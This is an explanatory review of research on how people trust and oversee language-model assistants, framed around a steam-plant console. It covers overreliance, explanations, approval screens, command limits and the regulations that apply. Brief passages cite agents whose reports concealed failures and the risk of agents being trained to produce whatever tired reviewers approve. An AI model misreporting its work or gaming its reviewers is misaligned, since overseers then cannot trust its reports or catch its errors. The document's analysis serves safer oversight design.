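Fluency is a weak cue for trust because a language model can sound competent while doing the job badly. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models as controllers in realistic radio exchanges. They scored about 4.1 out of 5 for handling callsigns and for conciseness, but only 2.1 for operational correctness. Giving the models a sample transcript made most of them sound more like a human controller but did not improve their scores.

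Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people can judge whether an answer is right by reading it. The 301 participants estimated how likely answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o were to be right. Given one right and one wrong answer with the models' ordinary explanations, a participant would rate the right one higher about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The probabilities the models assigned to their own answers, which participants never saw, would be higher for the right answer 75 to 78 percent of the time. These models, which are now old, held useful information about their own reliability that their text did not convey.

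Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An operator at the steam console therefore has no more reason to believe a three-paragraph diagnosis than a one-line diagnosis, unless they check the claims in the extra sentences.

### Stated confidence

In all of Steyvers and colleagues' experiments that varied the wording, phrases such as "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence. But models don't use such phrases reliably. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how models express doubt, describes them as often overconfident even when their accuracy is questionable. Hedging can also reassure people. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites a finding by Xu and colleagues that a medium level of uncertainty increased trust.

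Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether more detailed displays of uncertainty help. Each of their 192 participants answered eight difficult medical questions with access to prepared answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no measure of uncertainty. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on uncertain words.

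None of the displays improved accuracy, which was between 62 and 66 percent in every group. Shading the words raised agreement with the model from 67 to 73 percent. Scoring the steps led people to open fewer links and do fewer web searches, perhaps because they judged the answer from the display instead. Villavicencio and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement partly to the scores, because models' confidence scores are often too high, so the experiment doesn't show what accurate scores would do.

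### Explanations and sources

In an experiment reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered yes-or-no questions with help from a model that was right half the time. Each of the model's answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither.

| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
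| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

(Agreement with bare wrong answers was so high because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations increased people's agreement with the model whether it was right or wrong. Sources alone were the better cue because they raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source.

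The sources in that experiment were real and relevant. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, also tested random ones. Their 303 participants asked a chatbot their own questions, and some got answers with one or five citations. For part of this group, the citations were random links taken from other people's questions. Random citations also increased trust, but less than relevant ones did. Participants checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers. A page number in a plant assistant's answer may therefore reassure an operator who never opens the page, even if the page doesn't support the answer.

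### Consistency and past answers

Some wrong explanations contradict themselves. One in the 308-person experiment put more than two thirds of South America's people in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70 percent of wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations, compared with 83 percent of wrong answers with consistent ones. No right answer contained a contradiction, so contradictions are a sign of error, but only 3 of the 12 wrong explanations had one.

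Consistency between answers is a less useful sign that they are correct. In interviews for the same paper, some people became more confident because ChatGPT repeated its answer. But an assistant that reads the stuck sensor will keep answering "39 bar" even if the pressure has changed.

A long record of past answers should be the operator's best cue for how much to trust the assistant, provided the operator finds out which answers were wrong. When the assistant recommends a valve change and the pressure recovers, the operator has some evidence that the advice was sound, but an answer that cites an outdated procedure looks like another success if nobody notices the error.

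### Accepting wrong answers

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of helping people check a model's work. Each of 162 members of the public judged 15 statements that a model had supposedly extracted from science articles. About 30 percent of the statements were wrong. One group checked them against the full article, another against three retrieved passages, and the third against a language model's explanation. The last row of the table is calculated from the published averages.

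| | Full article | Retrieved passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 46 s | 33 s | 25 s |
| Statements accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Wrong statements caught | About 74% | About 81% | About 40% |

The problem is not visible in overall accuracy (third row), which did not differ reliably between the groups because people with the explanations accepted nearly all the right statements as well as most of the wrong ones. If only 5 percent of statements had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, the explanation group would have judged 95 percent of statements correctly, against 90 percent for the full-article group, while still missing most of the errors.

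The test was rather unfavorable to explanations. The researchers told the explaining model to justify whatever statement it received, but told participants that a different AI would check the statement. A model told to look for mistakes might have helped participants more.

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of overreliance in the mouse and keyboard activity of 77 participants from two universities. The participants used a model based on GPT-4 to rank survival equipment, summarise an article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had planted plausible but wrong information in the model's answers.

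In the trip task, people who kept more of the errors copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who kept fewer copied and pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the result. In the other tasks, people who relied heavily on the model tended to return to its answer for every item and skim the page instead of working on particular passages. People who relied on it less tended to read the task carefully before they started. A few hesitated over an answer, questioned the model and then accepted its reply.

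These are correlations, and the hesitation pattern comes from only nine people. The researchers had also instructed the model to defend its errors, so questioning it could hardly have helped. Console operators rarely copy and paste, but a plant could record whether they open the pressure trend before approving a recommendation.

Professionals accept wrong advice too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. Forty-four physicians, all with 20 hours of AI training, diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 percent of participants consulted the advice.

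Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. The adjusted gap, averaged over all six cases, was 14.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed advice contained errors in only three of the cases. If it did no harm in the other three, the gap in the cases with errors was about 28 points.

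The comparison group received correct advice, which may explain part of the gap, so the trial can't show that wrong advice was worse than none. But an experiment with 223 healthcare professionals, summarised in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, found that wrong AI recommendations lowered accuracy below the unaided level.

Physicians can also underuse good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' reasoning, although the model did well on its own.

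### How far the classic findings apply

The classic findings on trust and monitoring came from experiments with gauges, pumps and simple warning devices. Direct evidence that one of these findings also holds for people using a language model would come from an experiment that tested it with such users. Studies of related questions or other kinds of aid provide indirect evidence, and some of the claims are only inferences.

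*Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) studies a language model that explains what an automated agent is doing. The paper assumes that a fluent but wrong explanation misleads the operator, but acknowledges that nobody has tested this basic premise. It suggests that a study with about ten participants would show whether the premise holds.

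#### Trust that differs by topic

Trust is specific, in Lee and See's sense, when an operator trusts a machine for one job and doubts it for another. Suppose an assistant answers 98 percent of procedural questions correctly but only 70 percent of diagnostic ones, and the operator asks nine procedural questions for each diagnostic one. The overall success rate is about 95 percent, and an operator who applies that figure to everything will trust the diagnoses far too much. Experience corrects this slowly, because even after the operator has learned the outcomes of ten diagnoses, an estimate of the diagnostic success rate would typically be off by about 14 points.

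An operator can distrust a boiler controller with a poor record and still trust the other controllers, because they are separate devices. This is harder with an assistant, which answers the questions it handles well and the ones it handles badly in the same window and the same style. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that a model's versatility can create an "illusion of universal competence" that hides its limits in particular fields.

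People may manage better than that suggests. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, asked 192 users about answers that a model had made up. The users reported that such answers had not led them to blanket mistrust and that they adjusted their trust to the context and the stakes, though their actual behavior may differ. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a field study of British air traffic controllers, found that they keep learning where the "trust boundaries" of their tools lie. Controllers use the same tools every day and see the results on their screens, so they get more feedback than most chatbot users.

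The evidence on specificity is therefore indirect and points both ways.

#### Fewer errors and less checking

In the 1993 monitoring experiment, people caught far fewer failures when the automation's reliability was constant. Operators may likewise stop checking an assistant that is nearly always right. This is mostly an inference, because none of the experiments above varied the model's error rate and then measured how much people checked its answers over time.

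Some indirect support comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong, and the radiologists often followed the wrong ones. Every group saw the correct suggestions first, so the experiment doesn't show that the good record caused this. The suggestions were also just categories, with no sentences attached.

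People who see an assistant make errors may still not go back to checking its answers. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies. In the only one that deliberately introduced errors, people's stated trust fell more than their reliance did.

Operators may be able to check a more accurate assistant less often without making the plant less safe. If an assistant is wrong 7 percent of the time and the operator checks half of its answers, catching every error in that half, 3.5 percent of answers are wrong and unnoticed. If the assistant is wrong 1 percent of the time, at most 1 percent are, even if the operator never checks. Which errors remain matters more than how many. If they occur mostly during unusual faults, the operator will have stopped checking where a wrong answer does the most damage.

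#### What the answer leaves out

Students in Skitka and colleagues' study often missed events that their computer had failed to announce. An assistant that answers "39 bar, within limits" but doesn't mention that the trend is suspiciously flat could cause the same kind of omission error. This is only an inference, because the experiments on language models tested commission errors by planting false statements and measuring who accepted them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also takes its evidence on unflagged problems from non-AI automation.

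One result from the 308-person experiment makes the inference more plausible. Of the people who got a right answer without an explanation, 71 percent wanted to ask a follow-up question, compared with 28 percent of those who also got an explanation. For wrong answers, the share fell from 65 to 28 percent. People seem to stop searching sooner after a fuller answer, which is a problem if their next question would have revealed the missing fact.

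Operators might catch an omission in an answer more easily than a missed alarm, because an operator who asks about the pressure is already thinking about it, whereas nothing directs attention to an alarm that fails to sound.

#### Novices

Operators tend to use automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves, so a novice with little self-confidence should rely on it more. The evidence is strongest on this point, though most of it concerns experience and little of it concerns self-confidence or language models. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists rated 20 percent of mammograms correctly when the system's suggestion was wrong, compared with 46 percent for very experienced radiologists. When the suggestion was correct, the figures were 80 and 82 percent. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, cites earlier work in which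 less confident people sought more advice.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* comes closest to direct evidence. Lists of possible diagnoses from language models improved the performance of less-experienced physicians but not of specialists, and biased lists markedly reduced the gain. Novices therefore have the most to gain from an assistant and the most to lose, and relying on it can be sensible. When Steyvers and colleagues' participants, who mostly lacked expertise, overruled the model, they were right 33 percent of the time. The model was right on 39 percent of the same questions.

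Self-confidence is hard to study with an assistant that gives full answers. Villavicencio and colleagues' participants reported more confidence in their own final answers than in the model's, but they had often adopted the model's answer as their own.

### What a gauge cannot do

A gauge stuck at 39 bar looks the same as a working one that reads 39 bar. An assistant with the right data could answer that the reading is 39 bar but has not moved for 20 minutes and does not fit the steam flow. The operator could then ask why that matters or which other instrument to look at, which a gauge or alarm does not allow. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* argues that physicians can likewise use an explanation to verify the reasons for a suggested diagnosis.

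Experiments so far provide only modest evidence that explanations help. Explanations are useful when they expose a contradiction, but otherwise they mostly make people more likely to agree with the answer. In the study on rare blood diseases, adding the model's reasoning did not offset the harm done by biased answers.

One small study has tested follow-up questions. Sixteen people each answered three questions with ChatGPT, then tried again with prompts such as asking it why its answer might be wrong. They kept the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases, and all three changes corrected a wrong answer. ChatGPT's first answer had been right in 34 of 48 cases, so there was limited room to improve. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8, with little relation to whether they changed their answer.

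Admitting doubt gives the best results, but only under certain conditions. Steyvers and colleagues chose explanations whose wording matched the model's internal probability, so that "I am not sure" went with a low one. People's estimates then came closer to the model's true accuracy, which is better calibration in the strict sense, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers did not improve, presumably because people who know nothing about the subject have no answer of their own to replace a doubtful one.

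In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians advice from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, with deliberate errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of its advice on each case. Their reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half's (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial did not test the two cues separately, so it is unclear which one raised the scores.

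Operators are more like these physicians than like online volunteers, because they know the process and can look at other instruments. But the doubt in this trial came from a traffic light showing the average rating of three language models from different families, not from ChatGPT. At the steam console, three models given the same stuck reading of 39 bar would probably all approve the advice to add fuel.

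## Design measures against misplaced trust

Designers can guard against misplaced trust by changing what operators see, what they practise and when the advice appears. Most of these measures take time or attention, and the steam operator has only ten minutes after the alarm before the pipe reaches its limit.

### Showing the reasoning and the limits

Automation is transparent when people can see what it is doing, why, and what it expects to happen next. At the steam console, an opaque adviser would only recommend closing the fuel valve by 5 points. A transparent one would add that a unit downstream has shut down, that the pressure will pass 42 bar in two minutes, and that it has no reading of the steam flow.

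*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments. Overall, transparency improved situation awareness and performance without adding workload when people responded to proposals or supervised automation. However, the results varied between tasks, and about half the experiments were in military settings, with only one in a nuclear setting.

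Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* pooled ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. Transparency may still help in particular designs, but a plant would have to test its own design.

Explanations also take time to read. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, people had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject advice on which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. Transparency made their decisions more accurate, but it did not offset the harm from the shorter time limit.

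In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026), 24 US Army pilots did four tasks at once, and software could take over some of the work when it estimated that they were overloaded. Displays that showed the software's state and reasons raised workload by about 0.7 times the standard deviation of the pilots' differences (converted from the published effect size), and pilots understood the situation better without them. Vogl and colleagues recommend hiding such explanations by default and showing them on demand or in selected phases of a flight.

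The two sets of results may be compatible. Someone deciding on a proposal needs the reasons for it, so reading them is part of the job, whereas the pilots in Vogl and colleagues' study had to read about the automation while handling several other tasks.

The reasons a language model gives may also differ from what produced the answer. When ordinary software reports a limit, such as "no steam-flow reading for 20 minutes", the operator does not have to rely on the model's account of itself.

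### Practising with failures

In the simulated space capsule, seeing the aid fail once changed people's behaviour more than a run of correct diagnoses did. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), which appears to give an early account of the 1993 monitoring experiment, suggests that one failure may not be enough. The experimenters switched the automation off completely for the last 20 minutes. People who had worked with constant reliability then caught more faults than before, but still fewer than those who had worked with varying reliability.

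Feedback alone seems to be less effective. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* (2025), feedback meant to calibrate participants' trust did not improve how accurately they used the advice.

Failure training for operators who use an assistant could include a stuck gauge, an outdated procedure and a command with the wrong sign. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight other national agencies, recommends teaching staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses. The steam operator needs this skill, but the agencies cite no measurement of how much such training helps.

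Training can also continue on the job. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest planting known errors in an assistant's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. If an operator caught 16 of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate would be 80 percent, with a standard error of about 9 points, which is precise enough to tell a careful reviewer from one who approves nearly everything.

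Planted errors also make errors more common, which usually helps people keep watching. But they take up the operator's time and may lower trust in an assistant that didn't make them. If they are easier to spot than real errors, they overstate how well the operator catches real ones. In a live plant, separate software would have to cancel any planted command that the operator approved.

### Handing work back

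Adaptive automation moves tasks between person and machine during the work, either on a schedule or in response to the person's workload. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) pooled studies from 2000 to 2025 and found that adaptive automation reliably lowered workload and moderately improved performance.

In another experiment in the 1992 report, 24 young adults did three flight tasks, switching between manual and automated control every ten minutes. Automating one task generally helped with the others, though the benefit faded with practice. Parasuraman and colleagues found no lasting drop in performance when people returned to manual control. But people supervised the automated tasks poorly, reporting only 25 to 50 percent of the small irregularities the experimenters had built into them.

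*Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested whether a period of manual control helps people catch later automation failures. Some participants controlled the engine gauges manually for ten minutes in the middle of the experiment. Afterwards, they caught significantly more failures than participants whose automation had run throughout.

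At the steam console, two ten-minute spells of manual control would take 4 percent of an eight-hour shift. The pressure would probably vary more during them, and a fault could occur at the same time. The equivalent for an operator with an assistant is to diagnose some problems without it. This is slower, but it maintains the skill the operator needs to judge the assistant's diagnoses.

In Vogl and colleagues' study, pilots understood the situation much better when they chose when to hand over a task than when the software forced the change, by about 1.2 standard deviations. But an operator who relies on the controller may never choose to take over. A company could therefore require two manual spells per shift and let the operator pick quiet moments for them.

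### Judging before seeing the advice

An operator who first reads the assistant's advice, such as "add fuel", may look mainly for reasons to agree with it. In a commit-first design, the operator enters their own judgement before seeing the assistant's.

Suppose the operator alone is right in 80 percent of cases and the assistant in 93 percent, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases:

| | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
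|---|---|---|
| Operator right | 74 | 6 |
| Operator wrong | 19 | 1 |

The operator and the assistant disagree in about 25 of 100 cases, including 6 of the assistant's 7 errors. By concentrating on these cases, the operator has a chance to catch most of the wrong advice. This does not help if the operator gives way at every disagreement, which would seem sensible because the assistant is right in 19 of the 25. Each disagreement has to prompt the operator to check something else, such as a second gauge.

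Assuming that the two judgments are independent is also optimistic. If both are based on the stuck reading of 39 bar, both will be to add fuel, and the design will reveal no disagreement.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested a commit-first design and two other ways of making people think before they accept advice, with 199 participants. These designs reduced overreliance compared with adding explanations. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so operators might ask to have them removed.

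The time needed depends on how much the operator has to commit to. A full diagnosis could take six of the ten minutes available. Choosing between "more fuel", "less fuel" and "check the gauge" might take ten seconds and would still reveal most disagreements about what to do.

### Keeping the readings in view

Another measure is to show the original readings next to the assistant's answer. Beside "39 bar, within limits", the steam operator would see the flat pressure trend, the fuel valve opening further and the steam flow.

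The closest evidence comes from a study in which people checked statements about science articles. They caught about twice as many wrong statements when they saw retrieved passages as when they saw only a model's explanation. But showing people evidence doesn't guarantee that they will catch errors. In a study by Skitka and colleagues, students often followed wrong recommendations even though gauges on the same screen showed the correct readings.

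The readings should come straight from the control system. If the assistant picks the wrong channel and the software draws that channel's trend, the graph will match the wrong answer. A fixed set of trends for each part of the plant avoids this but takes up more of the screen. A voice-only assistant can't offer this check unless the operator is near a display.

### Approving commands

Approval becomes more important when an assistant can change settings. Suppose it proposes 1,000 commands and 1 percent of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches 82 percent of the errors lets about 2 of the 10 through, and one who catches 33 percent lets about 7 through. (These are the detection rates for varying and constant reliability in the 1993 experiment, so they only illustrate the range.)

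If each review takes 20 seconds, 1,000 reviews take about five and a half hours. The careful reviewer spends 41 minutes for each error caught, and the other reviewer spends 101 minutes. That time may be justified if an error could burst a pipe, but not if it would only waste some fuel.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer can see every error, but often the reviewer sees only the assistant's own summary. If the assistant drops a minus sign, it may send a steam target of 41 bar instead of 39 and report, "I am lowering the steam target by 1 bar, as you asked." The summary matches the operator's request, so reading it more carefully will not reveal the mistake.

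Let $N$ be the number of commands, $p$ the share that are wrong, $v$ the share of errors visible in what the reviewer sees, and $d$ the share of visible errors that the reviewer catches. The number of errors that get through is

$$N\,p\,(1 - v\,d)$$

Suppose a summary reveals only 3 errors in 10:

| What the reviewer sees | Errors let through if $d$ = 82% | Errors let through if $d$ = 33% |
|---|---|---|
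| The actual command, with every error visible | 1.8 | 6.7 |
| The assistant's summary, with 3 in 10 visible | 7.5 | 9.0 |

In this example, a careful reviewer who sees the summary does worse than a careless one who sees the actual command. Improving what reviewers see can therefore matter more than urging them to concentrate. The approval screen should take the old and new values directly from the command.

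Expert users also misplace their trust. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and cases in which agents' reports concealed failures.

### Limits on commands

The plant's controller compares the value in each command with a limit that engineers have set. If the assistant requests 45 bar and the limit is lower, the controller rejects the command, however convincing the assistant's summary is. Unlike a tired reviewer, this check works as well on the thousandth command as on the first.

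Limits and reviewers catch different errors. A range limit would miss the mistaken target of 41 bar, but a second limit could stop the target from changing by more than 0.1 bar a minute. The mistake would then need ten minutes to take full effect, which gives the operator a chance to notice it.

Suppose limits block half of the 10 wrong commands, and a reviewer who sees the actual commands catches 33 percent of the rest. About 3 wrong commands then get through, compared with about 7 if there were a reviewer but no limits. The worst commands are probably among those the limits block.

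The assistant must not be able to change these limits, and the limits must not rely on the same faulty data. A rule that forbids more fuel above 41.5 bar does nothing when the gauge sticks at 39. A cap on the valve opening for a given steam flow would still work, because it does not use that gauge. The American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* reports that participants in an international project suggested a related check, in which fixed rules or physics models corroborate an AI system's output.

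Somebody has to set the limits, and limits that are too tight can block the right action in an emergency. The operator would need a way to exceed some of them that the assistant can't use. The plant still needs automatic protection, such as the relief valve.

### Do AI agents crowd out human review?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An AI agent, a system that carries out many steps by itself, produces plans and results faster than a person can read them, and it asks for approval so often that people stop paying attention. Because people also do less of the underlying work, they lose the skill to recognise a bad plan.

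If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, they may train the agent to produce whatever tired reviewers approve, such as short, confident summaries. Review would then get worse even if reviewers tried as hard as before.

The early steps agree with Bainbridge's argument and with the experiments on monitoring. The evidence on AI agents is more limited. Much of it comes from programmers' own accounts and from studies of writing with chatbots, and none comes from control rooms. The training step is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues do not demonstrate it. It also depends on whether a supplier trains its models on operators' approvals, which a plant could forbid by contract.

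The paper argues that developers and employers can redesign how people review agents' actions. Besides commit-first designs and planted errors, it proposes letting agents act alone within set bounds, grouping related actions for review, rotating staff, and ensuring that reviewers don't benefit from approving actions. It does not test these measures.

Letting the assistant act alone within bounds gives the reviewer more time for the remaining commands, but it also lets some errors through unreviewed. If 900 of the 1,000 commands are routine and run without approval, the reviewer can spend 200 seconds instead of 20 on each of the other 100. But if errors are spread evenly, 9 of the 10 wrong commands now run without review. The redesign is an improvement only if the limits on what the assistant can do alone make those 9 nearly harmless. The reviewer still sees only one error in every 100 commands,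 so watching for errors is no easier than before.

Group review also needs adapting. A programmer can often inspect a batch of changes and undo the bad ones, but burned fuel can't be recovered. Plant operators would have to review the batch as a plan before carrying out any of it.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that better models will make review unnecessary, and reply that it relies on advances nobody has demonstrated. The objection still has some force. With no reviewer, an assistant that was wrong once in 1,000 commands would let through one error, fewer than the careful reviewer lets through when the assistant is wrong 1 percent of the time. But that error might come during an unusual fault, when handling it would require somebody who still understands the boiler.

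### What the rules require

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the human-oversight rule of the EU's AI Act, which applies to systems that the law classes as high-risk. Suppliers must build and deliver them so that the people overseeing them can do several things, "as appropriate and proportionate". Experiments suggest that people find most of these hard:

| What the law wants people to be able to do | What people did in experiments |
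|---|---|
| Monitor the system and detect anomalies | With other tasks to do, caught 33 to 82 percent of automation failures |
| Remain aware of automation bias | After training about it, followed less wrong advice but missed as many unreported problems |
| Interpret the output correctly | With explanations, agreed more with right and wrong answers alike |
| Disregard or override the output | As airline pilots, shut down an engine after a false fire message in every case |
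| Stop the system safely | As drivers, needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily after a takeover |

The article is unusual for a law in naming automation bias, but awareness is a weak remedy for it. The article sets no minimum for how many errors a reviewer must catch. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, it generally requires two people to verify a match separately. Separate checks matter because two-person crews who shared one computer's announcements did no better than pilots alone.

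These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026. The National Law Review notes that they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Machinery will get equivalent requirements through its own regulation.

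The rule may not apply to an assistant at all. In critical infrastructure, the Act covers AI that serves as a safety component, and under the amended law, a system meant only to assist users has no safety function. But the definition also includes components whose failure endangers people or property. The rule therefore probably does not apply to an assistant that only searches manuals, but it might apply to one that can change the fuel supply, if the plant belongs to a listed sector. The amendment also softened a general duty to train staff. Companies must now support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level of it.

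The guidance from CISA and its partners, published on 3 December 2025, is voluntary but more specific. It covers operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. It says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". It also advises companies to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and to set thresholds for falling back to systems without AI.

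The agencies warn that operators may miss what the AI misses, lose manual skills, and notice a problem only after it has escalated. They also want companies to compare the expected number of false alarms with the number of true ones. In the sensor program, this comparison showed that five in six alarms were false. The agencies leave open whether current tools for explaining AI are good enough for industrial control. This evidence supports their call for thresholds and alternative sensors more strongly than their hope that human oversight will catch the AI's errors.

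Nuclear regulators ask for the most proof that operators can do their jobs. Morrow and Hughes Green (2026), who work at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describe its approach in *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*. The NRC's new rule for advanced reactors, Part 53, became final in 2026 and requires designs to reflect "state-of-the-art human factors principles". Applicants have to analyse what operators must notice, decide and do, then show that operators can do it in realistic normal and abnormal scenarios.

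Under NRC's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026), the depth of review depends on how novel the design is and how important it is to safety. The staff review the details of screens and alarms using *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (2026), by O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues. The guidelines have sections on automation and on degraded instruments, both relevant to the stuck gauge, but no section devoted to conversational assistants.

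Testing operators with the finished design fits the evidence best, because it measures what people do instead of assuming it. But such tests usually include too few trials to estimate the rate of rare errors. If ten crews each receive one wrong recommendation from an assistant and all ten reject it, crews could still be missing as many as one in four wrong recommendations, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. To show that they miss fewer than one in 20, the applicant would need 59 such trials with no misses, using crews who were not expecting the assistant to fail.
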